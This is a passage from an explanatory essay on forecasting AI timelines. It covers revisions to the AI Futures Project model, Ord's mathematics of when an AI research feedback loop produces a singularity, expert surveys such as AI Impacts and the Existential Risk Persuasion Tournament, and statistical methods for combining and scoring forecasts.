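The update does not break down the shift in Kokotajlo's median, but a rough calculation can separate the effect of his last change from the rest. In April 2026, his old median was about 43 months away. If the whole wait shrinks in proportion to the doubling time, shortening the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 reduces the wait to 31 months and moves the median to about November 2028. Cutting the required horizon to a third removes 1.6 doublings, or another six months at the new pace, which moves the median to May 2028, close to the one he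 published.

Making the changes in the opposite order gives the same final date but attributes more of the shift to the lower requirement, because each of the 1.6 doublings then takes 5.5 months. Depending on the order, the lower requirement accounts for six to nine months of the roughly 18-month shift, or between a third and a half.

The same method moves Lifland's median from early 2032 to about January 2031. The remaining six months or so must come from the other changes, such as the new models' high scores.

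Kokotajlo and colleagues give three reasons for revising the doubling time: METR's new tasks had made the measured trend steeper, new models had stayed on the fast trend since 2024, and they had looked again at the existing data. Only the performance of the new models was new evidence about AI. The other two reasons were changes in how progress was measured and how existing data was interpreted.

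Kokotajlo's requirement is an assumption, but he lowered it because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The model's release therefore affected his forecast through both the trend and the requirement. Both changes may be reasonable, since a model's score and its usefulness in practice are different kinds of evidence. But if he was impressed by the same abilities that had raised the score, he counted some of the evidence twice.

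#### Three ways to anchor the model

By August the group was less satisfied with time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, write that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They added two other ways to set the required level of capability. One extends the trend in the leading AI company's revenue, which has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities. The other, their favourite, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies.

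A simplified version of the uplift method has only three inputs. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the quantity that grows exponentially is the uplift minus 1:

wait = doubling time × log₂[(required uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median estimates are 2 for the present uplift, 5 months for the doubling time and 20 for the required uplift. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time, with time measured from mid-August 2026.

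| Input changed | Wait | Date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Present uplift is 4 | 13 months | September 2027 |
| Present uplift is 1.04 | 44 months | April 2030 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 15 months | November 2027 |
| Required uplift is 32 | 25 months | September 2028 |

All these alternatives come from the update. An uplift of 4 is the average answer in an Anthropic staff survey, while 1.04 is the low end of the range in a METR study that METR believes underestimated the effect. The required uplift of 32 is the full model's median.

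The doubling time of 3.5 months also depends on Anthropic's surveys, which put the uplift at 1.25 and, about seven months later, at 4. Lifland and colleagues lengthened the raw result of two months because the later model, Claude Mythos Preview, was above Anthropic's usual trend. But the first figure is a median among people selected for heavy use of Anthropic's coding tool, and the second is a geometric mean, so they may not measure the same thing. Lifland and colleagues also suspect that staff overestimate the uplift. That would have little effect on the growth rate unless the exaggeration grew between the surveys.

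The three anchors gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason to be somewhat more confident. This is weaker evidence than agreement between three separate models would be, because the same people chose the inputs for all three anchors and the anchors feed into the same larger model. The update acknowledges that the forecasters may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views, and that Lifland saw results from the simple uplift model before setting his own uplift inputs.

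Lifland's and Kokotajlo's dates have also not converged, although the two share a model and most of their evidence. When a reader pointed this out in the comments, Lifland called it "somewhat concerning". New results cannot quickly narrow the gap between two forecasts if the forecasters disagree mainly about inputs that those results do not measure.

The August forecasts are conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible. Only some of the group had previously assumed this, so a reader could have compared their medians without knowing that they were for different conditions. AI Futures Project had published no later timelines update by 24 November 2026.

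### When the research loop has a pole

All the later models contain a feedback term, in which better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Whether this term creates a pole depends on two opposing effects. Ord starts from a standard equation for the growth of ideas:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β is positive, because ideas get harder to find. If L stays fixed, A grows more slowly than exponentially.

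Now suppose that AI does all the research and that A measures its efficiency. The labour available is then the amount of computing hardware, C, multiplied by A. Substituting C × A for L gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

With fixed hardware, A has a pole if λ is greater than β. Take λ = 0.6. If β is 0.5, the exponent on A is 1.1, and the pole comes ten years after growth reaches 100% a year. If β is 0.3, the exponent is 1.3 and the pole comes just over three years after that point. If β is 0.7, the exponent is 0.9 and there is no pole. A simulation that draws β evenly from 0.3 to 0.9 would give a pole in half its runs, so its long-run results would mix explosions with steadily weakening growth.

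The equation also assumes that AI does all the research. As long as people do an essential part of it, research labour grows more slowly than A, and the feedback is weaker. Cunningham and colleagues estimated in September 2026 that the feedback loop was not yet self-sustaining.

#### Why the cycle time has to shrink

Ord calls the length of each cycle of designing, training and testing a new model the generation time. If this has a minimum, even an exponent above 1 gives no true pole, as with the three-month limit in Solomonoff's model. Only a finite number of cycles fit into any period, and each adds a finite amount, so A stays finite however large the gains become.

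A pole requires infinitely many cycles in a finite time. Solomonoff's model meets this condition because each cycle takes half as long as the one before, but shrinking cycles are not always enough. If the first cycle takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, the fourth a quarter, and so on, the cycles shrink towards zero but their total length grows without limit, so there is no pole. Ord proves that a pole appears exactly when the lengths of all the cycles add up to a finite time and the gains add up to an infinite amount. The gain per cycle can stay constant or even shrink, as long as the total gain has no upper limit.

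The generation time is easily confused with the doubling time, but the doubling time can shrink while the generation time stays the same. If two training runs take six months each, and the first multiplies A by four and the second by 16, the doubling time halves. In the AI 2027 curve, the sixteenth doubling takes less than a month. That could happen with models released several months apart, if each release brought several doublings. The pole at 45 months, however, would need release cycles that shrink towards zero.

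Ord doubts that cycles can shrink this far, because each kind of improvement probably needs some minimum time. A successor to the most advanced chipmaking machines takes decades to develop, and better methods of training a model take months. An AI system can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but the gains would soon run out if the model itself stayed the same. He thinks growth could plausibly speed up as machines took over the research, settle at a much faster exponential rate, and finally level off.

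In August 2026, the AI Futures Model was updated to include the time needed to retrain an AI model after researchers find a better algorithm. This made very fast takeoffs less likely.

A few years of growth data cannot show whether a pole lies ahead. Ord describes a system whose capability grows by 10%, 20% and 30% in successive months. If the pattern continued, capability would eventually outgrow any exponential but never become infinite, because the monthly growth rate would rise by only 10 percentage points each month. A forecaster who fitted a hyperbola to those three months would wrongly predict a pole.

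A pole in one measure also doesn't imply a pole in intelligence. METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like the average time between failures. It could become infinite for an AI system that never failed at the kinds of tasks in the suite but still lacked abilities the suite does not test, such as learning on the job. The infinite horizon in the AI 2027 curve might therefore describe perfect reliability on one kind of work.

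### What the interval leaves out

A Monte Carlo interval includes only the uncertainties the forecaster builds into the simulation. In April 2025 these were the required horizon, the doubling time and the choice among three growth curves. They did not include possible mistakes in the code or uncertainty about the 10% change per doubling, which Lifland soon replaced with a distribution.

The code contained a mistake. Lifland and Jurkovic had meant the amount by which AI's research speed-up exceeds 1 to grow exponentially. If AI made research 1.1 times as fast at the start and 8.5 times as fast once the superhuman coder arrived, it should have made research 1.87 times as fast halfway there, but the program calculated 3.06. The error made the median about nine months too early, and running more simulations would not have corrected it.

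Some omissions tend to make the dates too early. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* notes that working inside a model makes it hard to consider every factor, and both FutureSearch and AI Futures Project gave significant probability to something outside their models causing a long delay. Forecasters therefore adjust the results by hand. In 2025 Lifland's model gave December 2028, but he published a median of 2030 to allow for unknown problems. In August 2026 he again allowed for unknown problems, but made a smaller adjustment because he considered the new model better tested.

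Disappointing results can also make the forecast less certain. Replying to a reader, AI Futures Project explained that if the automated coder appears to be further away, the probability spreads over more years, and that computing power and human labour also grow more slowly in those later years.

The third author of the August update, Brendan Halstead, gave figures for his adjustment. The model put the chance of an automated coder at 70% by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead found this too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. One way to arrive at his numbers is to suppose that there is a 25% chance that the model is wrong, and that in that case the chances are only 30% and 50%:

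0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 30% = 60%

0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50% = 80%

A forecaster who thought the model was as likely to be wrong as right would get 50% by January 2030 and 70% by January 2035. Simulating the model can't show how likely it is to be right, because every run assumes its equations are correct.

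## Turning expert opinion into a median and a range

A forecaster who does not trust any single equation can ask experts for a date and let each of them weigh trends, models and hunches in their own way. Turning their answers into a median and a range usually takes five steps:

1. Define the event.
2. Choose the respondents.
3. Ask each of them for the years by which the event reaches certain probabilities, or for its probability by certain years.
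4. Fit a curve to each person's answers to get a full probability distribution.
5. Combine the distributions into one.

### AI Impacts' surveys

The longest-running survey of this kind is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which began in 2016. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the survey's fourth edition, which came out in September 2026. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 third edition's method in detail.

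The event is "high-level machine intelligence", when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents are asked to consider only whether this is feasible, not whether anyone has adopted it, and to assume that science continues without major disruption. Reaching this point would remove the human bottlenecks that hold back growth in economists' models, though it is not a singularity in Nordhaus's sense.

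In 2023 the survey team emailed researchers who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals. Of the 18,459 with working addresses, 2,778 (15%) responded. Half the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the event to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. The other half estimated the probability that it would happen within 10, 20 and 40 years.

The team then fitted a gamma distribution, a lopsided curve with a long upper tail, to each person's three answers. The curve has only two adjustable constants, so it often misses one of the three points. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) found a respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, while the fitted curve gave 99.98%. But when he refitted the data with curves that pass through all three points, the combined result hardly changed.

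The team combines the curves by averaging everyone's probabilities for each year. If one person's curve gives 20% by 2040 and another's gives 60%, the combined curve gives 40%. The headline date is the year in which the combined curve reaches 50%.

| Answers collected | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | – | 2061 | – |
| 2022 | About 700 | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
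| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The last row comes from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest edition. The answers were 21 months old on publication, so 2042 reflects what researchers thought before GPT-5.

The forecast date for AI being able to do every task moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, its largest change. The dates for 32 narrower tasks moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. Most of these tasks were already expected within ten years, so their dates could not move much earlier. Even so, the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two surveys seems to have changed researchers' general outlook more than their views on particular tasks.

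### Every task or every occupation

The table's last column comes from a second question, about when machines could do every human occupation better and more cheaply than people. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet researchers put the date for occupations later than the date for tasks, by 69 years in the 2023 survey and 56 years in the 2024 survey. Respondents were randomly assigned to the questions, so the gap comes from the questions rather than from differences between the groups.

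Grace and colleagues do not know the cause, but they suggest several possibilities:

- Only the question about tasks tells people to assume that science continues undisrupted.
- Before the question about all occupations, respondents consider four particular ones, including surgeon and truck driver, and name one they expect to be among the last that machines take over. Thinking about hard cases may make full automation seem further away.
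- People may include physical work when they think of occupations but not when they think of tasks.
- Some may imagine machines actually replacing workers, although the question concerns only what is feasible.

Works that cite the survey and report a date mostly choose the earlier one, which is for tasks rather than occupations. Adamczewski checked 20 works that cited the 2023 edition and found seven that reported at least one of the two dates. Six gave only the date for tasks, and one gave both.

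He prefers to pool the answers to both questions with equal weight, which, with a different way of averaging, gives a median of 2073. A single number prevents people from picking the date they like, but reporting both dates is safer because respondents may have understood the questions as two different events, in which case 2073 is not a forecast of either.

### Asking for a year or a probability

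The form of the question matters even when the event stays the same. These are the median raw answers from 2023 about machines that can do every task:

| Asked for a number of years | Median answer | Asked for a probability | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until a 10% chance | 5 years | Within 10 years | 10% |
| Until a 50% chance | 20 years | Within 20 years | 30% |
| Until a 90% chance | 50 years | Within 40 years | 50% |

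Respondents asked to name a year gave an even chance after 20 years, while those asked to name a probability gave one after 40. After curve-fitting and averaging, the waits were 17 and 34 years, or 2040 and 2057. The published date of 2047 gives the two groups equal weight. Earlier editions of the survey showed the same effect of question wording, and Grace and colleagues do not know which form of the question is more accurate.

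Asking experts about past progress can produce a much later forecast. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) describes an informal survey in which Hanson asked about ten AI experts what share of the distance to human-level ability their own subfield had covered in the previous 20 years. About half answered between 5% and 10%. At a steady pace, covering the full distance would take 200 to 400 years. The 2016 survey included similar questions, and the answers did not appear to imply such long timelines, although nobody had analysed them carefully.

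### One set of answers, several medians

Suppose three experts, A, B and C, each think the event has a constant chance of happening every year. Their medians are 10, 20 and 200 years from now.

| | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 50 years | Within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 75% | 97% | 99.9% |
| B | 29% | 50% | 82% | 97% |
| C | 3% | 7% | 16% | 29% |
| Average | 28% | 44% | 65% | 75% |

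The median of the three medians is 20 years. The averaged distribution reaches 50% only after about 25½ years, because C's low probabilities lower the average. The difference is much greater in the tail, where B reaches 80% after 46 years and the averaged distribution after 150.

The experts' medians range from 10 to 200 years, but B's 80% forecast interval runs from 3 to 66 years and would be just as wide if A and C agreed with B completely.

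If C's median were 2,000 years instead of 200, the median of the medians would still be 20, and the averaged distribution would reach 50% only about three years later. But the mean of the three medians would rise from 77 years to 677. In the 2023 survey, the mean answer for the number of years until a 50% chance of full automation of occupations was 784,000. The survey team recorded "never" as 100 million years, so eight "never" answers in a thousand would be enough to produce that figure.

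Adamczewski combines people's forecasts by taking the median probability for each year, which in the example follows B. This usually gives a narrower distribution than averaging, because it ignores how far the other forecasts are from the middle. He has very low confidence that this method is an improvement.

He also considered the geometric mean of odds, which gives more weight to extreme probabilities than an ordinary average does. If two people answer 1% and 10%, it gives 3.2%, while the ordinary average is 5.5%. If the first person answers 0.1% instead, it falls to 1.0%, while the ordinary average falls only to about 5%. But a single answer of 0% makes the result zero, and many respondents answered exactly 0% or 100%.

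The next table shows his results for the 2023 answers. His recalculated median for occupations is a few years earlier than the published one.

| Questions and method | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, average probability | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations, average probability | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both together, median probability | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

These dates don't show how much respondents disagree. With both questions pooled, a quarter of respondents gave the event less than a 1% chance by 2048, and another quarter gave it more than 60%.

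The charts in the published surveys show a narrow band around the combined curve. This band is a 95% confidence interval for the average, but readers can easily mistake it for the range of opinion. A band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the entire chart. To calculate the confidence interval, analysts draw many new samples from the existing respondents, allowing repeats, and see how much the average changes. The band was narrower in 2023 than in 2022 because the sample was larger, not because researchers had come to agree.

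### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute organised a four-month tournament for 80 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts on shorter-term questions) and 89 experts on AI and other threats to humanity. Participants worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and had incentives to be accurate.

One question concerned the first AI system that could pass a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to expose it, answer questions well in many fields, solve programming problems of the kind used in job interviews, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from no more than 100 hours of play. Hadshar reports the results in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, a post written with the institute.

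| Group | Forecasters | Median | "90% confidence interval" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 32–34 | 2060 | 2035–2120 |
| All experts | 23–24 | 2046 | 2029–2097 |
| AI experts only | 9 | 2046 | 2029–2100 |

The label on the last column is misleading. Each forecaster could give a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile, and the notes to the table imply that each date is the group's median answer for one of these. The superforecasters' median date for a 5% chance of the event having happened was therefore 2035, and their median date for a 95% chance was 2120, though the two dates may come from different forecasters.

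This is a forecast interval for a typical member of the group, so recruiting a thousand more superforecasters would not narrow it the way it would narrow a confidence interval. The interval also doesn't show how much the superforecasters disagree with one another. Hadshar reports only how the spread of opinion changed during the tournament. The standard deviation of the superforecasters' medians fell by 38%, while that of the AI experts' medians rose by 35%.

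Despite the 2060 date, superforecasters thought an economic singularity by 2070 was unlikely. In a survey after the tournament, their median probability was 13% for AI that could fully replace human labour, or transform the economy as much, by 2070. It was 3.8% for at least one year of world economic growth above 15% by then, a lower threshold than the 20% Nordhaus uses.

The same survey asked for the chance of growth above 15% by 2100, and the superforecasters' median was 3%. The full group of experts gave 16% by 2070 but only 10% by 2100. An event cannot be less likely to happen by 2100 than by 2070, so some respondents must have answered inconsistently. Probabilities like these are too rough for a difference of a few points to mean much.

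### When the median leaves out "never"

A forecaster can turn a conditional median into an overall one by accounting for the chance that the condition is not met. Suppose a panel of experts gives an 80% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of intellectual tasks, will exist before 2100. If it does, their median date is 2050.

The other 20% covers arrival after 2100 and no arrival at all. To get the overall median, let c be the share of the conditional distribution that lies before it:

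0.80 × c = 0.50, so c = 0.625

The overall median is the 62.5th percentile of the conditional distribution. It falls after 2050, by an amount that depends on how the probability after 2050 is spread. The table compares the result if every year from 2050 to 2100 is equally likely with the result if the yearly chance declines steadily to zero in 2100.

| Chance before 2100 | Conditional percentile needed | Overall median, even spread | Overall median, declining spread |
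|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50th | 2050 | 2050 |
| 90% | 56th | 2056 | 2053 |
| 80% | 62.5th | 2062 | 2057 |
| 60% | 83rd | 2083 | 2071 |
| 50% | 100th | 2100 | 2100 |

At 80%, the overall median moves 7 to 12 years later. If the yearly chance fell quickly after 2050, the shift would be smaller.

For a real panel, this calculation would only be approximate, because the 80% and the 2050 would be medians of separate answers. People who are confident that AGI will arrive this century may also expect it earlier than others do. An exact calculation would find each person's overall median and then combine them.

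A panel's median can also hide wide disagreement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys that the Forecasting Research Institute runs with computer scientists, economists and other experts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 result from this panel on whether AI will solve a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the likelihood at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%.

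### Ninety-five predictions

Many experts have predicted dates outside surveys. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) studied 95 predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. To compare them, Armstrong reduced each one to a single date. If a forecaster gave a year with a 50% chance, Armstrong used that year, and if a forecaster gave a range, he used its midpoint.

The predictions varied widely, and gaps of fifty years were common. Even so, 21 of the 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%) put AI 16 to 25 years after the time of writing. Armstrong and Sotala call the expert figure weak evidence that experts prefer this range, perhaps because it is close enough to make their work seem relevant but too distant to embarrass them during their careers. They find the similarity between experts and non-experts more damaging, because it suggests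 that expertise adds nothing.

The resemblance could also arise because journalists and writers get their dates from experts. The study found that 15 failed predictions had similar waits to the rest, but that comparison is biased, because a prediction with a long wait could have failed by 2012 only if it was very old.

AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* revisits the same collection. It removes duplicates, survey results and other unsuitable entries and adds a few predictions, leaving 65. The median date stayed at 2030. Reducing each prediction to a single date is a bigger problem than the unsuitable entries. Someone who expects AI "in about 100 years" and someone who expects it "within about 100 years" may mean much the same thing, but using the midpoint of the second person's range could put their dates 50 years apart.

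In AI Impacts' surveys, the median predicted wait for AI fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024, a drop of 27 years in eight. This does not fit the idea that AI is always about 20 years away. Because the median is now close to 20 years, the next few surveys will be a better test of that idea.

#### The Maes–Garreau law

A more cynical theory is that people predict the technology will arrive just in time to save them from death. In 1993 Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, listed colleagues who had publicly predicted that people would be able to copy their minds into computers. The dates tended to fall around each person's seventieth birthday. The writer Kevin Kelly later named the pattern the Maes–Garreau law, after Maes and the author Joel Garreau. His evidence for it was anecdotal.

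Armstrong and Sotala tested a strict version, in which people expect AI to arrive at the very end of their lives. They could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of these (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

If people tied their dates to their own lifespans, older people would predict shorter waits. A 30-year-old who expected to live to 80 would say 50 years, and a 70-year-old would say 10. AI Impacts found almost no correlation (−0.017) between age and predicted wait. Both tests used predictions of human-level AI rather than mind-copying, so they do not directly check Maes's original list, but they do show that forecasters have no good reason to adjust AI dates for the predictor's age.

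### Who answers

Selection is a better reason to adjust a date, because people who expect AI soon are more likely to work on it. People also generally underestimate how long their own projects will take. Among predictions made since 2000, AI Impacts found a median predicted date of 2033 for researchers working on AGI and 2051 for other AI researchers. It also found that dates in public statements are roughly a decade earlier than those in surveys of similar people, probably because people with exciting views are more eager to publish them.

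Selection does not always affect the median. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed four groups about machines that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. AI Impacts lists the results by group:

| Group | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI conference | 72 | 65% | 2040 | 2065 |
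| Philosophy and theory of AI conference | 43 | 49% | 2048 | 2080 |
| 100 leading AI researchers | 29 | 29% | 2040 | 2075 |
| Greek AI association | 26 | 10% | 2050 | 2093 |

The AGI enthusiasts and the leading researchers had the same 50% date. The main difference was that the enthusiasts thought a long delay was less likely. But each group was so small that a few different answers could have changed the medians.

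Low response rates can cause another selection bias, since people who find the subject exciting may be more likely to reply. In 2023 the AI Impacts team tried to limit this by keeping its invitations vague and offering everyone $50. It found no sign that non-response had changed the results much. However, respondents with a first degree from Asia expected machines to be able to do every task 11 years earlier than the others did.

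Forecasts may also depend on where respondents work. Portfolio reports that the latest edition probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences from which the survey draws its sample. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the companies. If academics also expect later dates, including more company staff would make the median earlier. Company staff know the most about unreleased systems, but they also have money and careers that depend on rapid progress.

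The median date can move by more than a decade when both the sample and the definition change. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers in October 2026 about AI that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22% thought it already existed, 24% expected it within two years, and 19% within three to five years. The median response is therefore in the last of these groups, between 2029 and 2031. AI Impacts' latest survey gave 2042, but it asked about machines that are better and cheaper than people at everything, and its respondents had seen almost two fewer years of progress.

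### Why ask experts anyway

Expert judgement is hard to avoid. Despite their criticism, Armstrong and Sotala point out that even a forecast based on computer speed needs someone to decide why computer speed is the right measure. Kurzweil had to choose his billionfold threshold, and Lifland and Kokotajlo had to choose the time horizon an automated coder would need. A survey at least collects many such judgements instead of one.

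Grace and colleagues accept that their respondents have no special skill at forecasting and see signs that their answers are not accurate across the survey's questions. But AI researchers know the technology and have watched it improve, and the average of many noisy guesses can be more accurate than most of them. Averaging helps when people's errors point in different directions, but even thousands of answers won't correct the error if everyone has misread the same trend.

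In the research that Armstrong and Sotala review, experts perform well on repeated tasks with quick feedback and on problems they can break into parts. Experts predicting the date of human-level AI get no such feedback. A forecaster can make better use of experts by asking about smaller, nearer steps, such as when AI will complete a particular kind of research task, and using the answers as inputs to a model.

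The choice of expert should also depend on the question. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that disagreement over whether AGI would transform society comes mainly from different views of history and technological change, not from differences in technical knowledge, and that the debate needs a broader idea of expertise. An AI researcher may have a well-informed view of when a machine could do an electrician's job. Whether economic growth then reaches 20% a year also depends on how quickly firms, regulators and power companies respond. Economists and historians have studied that kind of change more closely.

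## Combining estimates into one date and testing it

A forecaster who has extended a trend, read a survey and run an economic model has three distributions of dates and usually wants to combine them into one. The combined median can shift by decades depending on what the forecaster averages and how much weight they give each method.

In an invented example, the median wait is 5 years according to the trend, 20 years according to the survey and 80 years according to the economic model. Each distribution is lognormal, and the natural logarithm of the wait has a standard deviation of 0.6. The 90th percentile is therefore e^(1.28 × 0.6) = 2.16 times the median, and the 10th percentile is the median divided by 2.16.

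| Years from now | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend | 2.3 | 5 | 11 |
| Survey | 9.3 | 20 | 43 |
| Economic model | 37 | 80 | 173 |
| All three, averaging probabilities | 3.6 | 20 | 110 |
| All three, averaging dates | 16 | 35 | 76 |
| All three, averaging logarithms of dates | 9.3 | 20 | 43 |
| All three, averaging log odds | 11 | 20 | 35 |

### Averaging probabilities, dates or odds

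Averaging probabilities produces a linear pool:

F(t) = w₁F₁(t) + w₂F₂(t) + w₃F₃(t)

Here F₁, F₂ and F₃ are the three methods' probabilities that the event happens within t years, and the weights w add up to 1. For t = 10, the trend gives 88%, the survey 12% and the economic model almost 0%, so with equal weights the pooled probability is 33%. It reaches 50% at 20 years and 67% at 40.

The pool has a wide band because it includes the disagreement between the methods. In logarithms of years, the variance within each method is 0.36 and the variance of the three methods' medians is 1.28, so disagreement makes up 78% of the total. Its share may be smaller among real experts. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, disagreement between people accounts for about half of the variation in forecasts, and individual uncertainty accounts for the other half.

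Averaging dates means taking the mean of the three 10th percentiles, then the mean of the three medians, and so on. Distant dates dominate the result because they add the most years to each average. In the example, the economic model supplies 80 of the 105 years that go into the average median. Averaging the logarithms of the dates avoids this and, in the example, exactly reproduces the survey's distribution. Neither method widens the band to reflect disagreement among the three forecasts. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, notes that this makes the combined forecast sharper and more confident than a linear pool.

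The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. Averaging the logarithms of the odds is equivalent to taking their geometric mean, so extreme probabilities again carry extra weight. For a date 11.4 years ahead, the three methods give probabilities of 92%, 17% and 0.06%. Their ordinary average is 36%, but averaging the log odds gives 10%, because the economic model's probability is so close to zero. The resulting band is proportionally narrower than any single method's, although the methods' medians differ by a factor of 16.

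#### Which average to use

Whether to average probabilities or odds depends on why the estimates differ. *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers someone who hears different probabilities from two experts and doesn't know which to trust. If one expert must be right and each is equally likely to be, the ordinary average of their probabilities is correct. Averaging odds makes more sense when each expert has weighed all their available evidence and the forecaster wants to combine their knowledge.

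Methods for dating a singularity mostly contradict one another. For example, growth cannot both stay exponential and become infinite at a finite date. A linear pool, which is a weighted average of the methods' probability distributions, is therefore usually the better way to combine them. Halstead's adjustment to the AI Futures Model, which allowed for the chance that the model was wrong, can be read as a linear pool.

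The main objection to linear pools is that they are too wide. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) proves this for pools of well-calibrated forecasts, meaning forecasts whose 80% intervals, for example, contain the outcome 80% of the time. It also points out that the extra width helps when the original forecasts are overconfident. Forecasts of a singularity probably are overconfident, since their intervals tend to leave out the chance that the equation is wrong.

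Taylor and Meng (2023), in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*, review studies from other fields in which averaging the forecast values worked better for economic surveys, averaging probabilities worked better for expert judgements in many fields, and results for electricity prices were mixed. They propose a compromise between the two methods, but choosing the right compromise requires a record of past outcomes.

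*Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (Cunen, Roksvåg and colleagues, 2025) combines two forecasts of the first hard freeze of autumn at 103 places in and around Norway. Records of past freezes can show how much weight each forecast deserves. Singularity forecasts can't be weighted this way because there are no past singularities to check them against.

Their study does offer a useful way to handle a method with a limited range. One of the forecasts stopped on 15 November, so they treated every simulated autumn without a freeze by then as having one at some unknown later date. Similarly, a forecaster who trusts a trend for only ten years can use the probability it gives for that period and rely on other methods after that.

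Averaging dates also fails when a method allows for "never". If an economic model gives a 30% chance that the event never happens, it has no 80th-percentile date to average. Averaging probabilities avoids this problem, because the pooled chance of "never" is the weighted average of the methods' chances.

### Methods that share data

In the linear pool, giving the trend half the weight and the others a quarter each cuts the median from 20 years to about 11 without any new evidence. Giving the economic model half the weight instead raises the median to 35 years. The median is this sensitive to the weights because it lies in a gap between the methods' estimates, where the pool's cumulative probability rises slowly.

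A forecaster can make the same change without noticing. Suppose they add a fourth method that extends the same trend with a slightly different curve and also gets 5 years. With four equally weighted methods, the trend now gets half the total weight, and the median again falls to 11 years.

Many published forecasts rely on overlapping data. For example, a threshold date based on METR's time horizons, a date from a hyperbola fitted to them, the AI Futures Model's date and the estimate of an expert who has studied METR's chart all rely partly on the same measurements. An error in those measurements would push all four dates in the same direction.

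If n estimates are equally accurate and every pair of their errors has correlation ρ, their average is as informative as

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.5, three estimates are worth 1.5 independent ones, ten are worth 1.8, and no number of them is worth more than 2. Nobody can measure ρ for singularity dates, but a forecaster can list the data behind each method, group the methods that share it, and divide the weight among the groups before dividing it within them.

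### How earlier forecasts have fared

Nobody can score a singularity date before the event, but many of the people and models that produced such dates have also produced near-term predictions, which can be checked sooner.

#### AI Impacts' milestones

AI Impacts asked researchers in 2016 when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as writing a high-school history essay. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023) compared their median dates with what had happened. Six medians were too early and six too late. The only result outside the researchers' 90% range was for the video game *Angry Birds*, at which AI had still not beaten the best humans.

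A new group of researchers answered the same questions in 2022 and did much worse. Alexander counted nine milestones that AI had reached, all earlier than predicted and eight outside the 90% range. ChatGPT reached five of them about three months after the survey, although the researchers had expected them to take between four and ten years. The researchers also expected AI to play poker at championship level in 2027, although it had already done so in 2019.

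Nine milestones came early and none came late, partly because the forecasts were graded so soon. The earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024, so no milestone could yet be late. The eight large misses are better evidence, because if each of the 32 milestones had less than a 10% chance of such a miss, there should have been about three at most.

The surveys were six years apart, and the typical predicted date was three years later in the second. Alexander suggests that many respondents pick a number of years that sounds reasonable, such as six for a problem that seems hard but not impossible, and would pick the same number whenever someone asked. This would explain why similar answers looked accurate in 2016 and foolish in 2022.

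#### Benchmarks

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament has produced more precise scores. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the tournament's 38 questions with known answers. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and domain experts 24.6%. The biggest surprise came in July 2025, when AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%.

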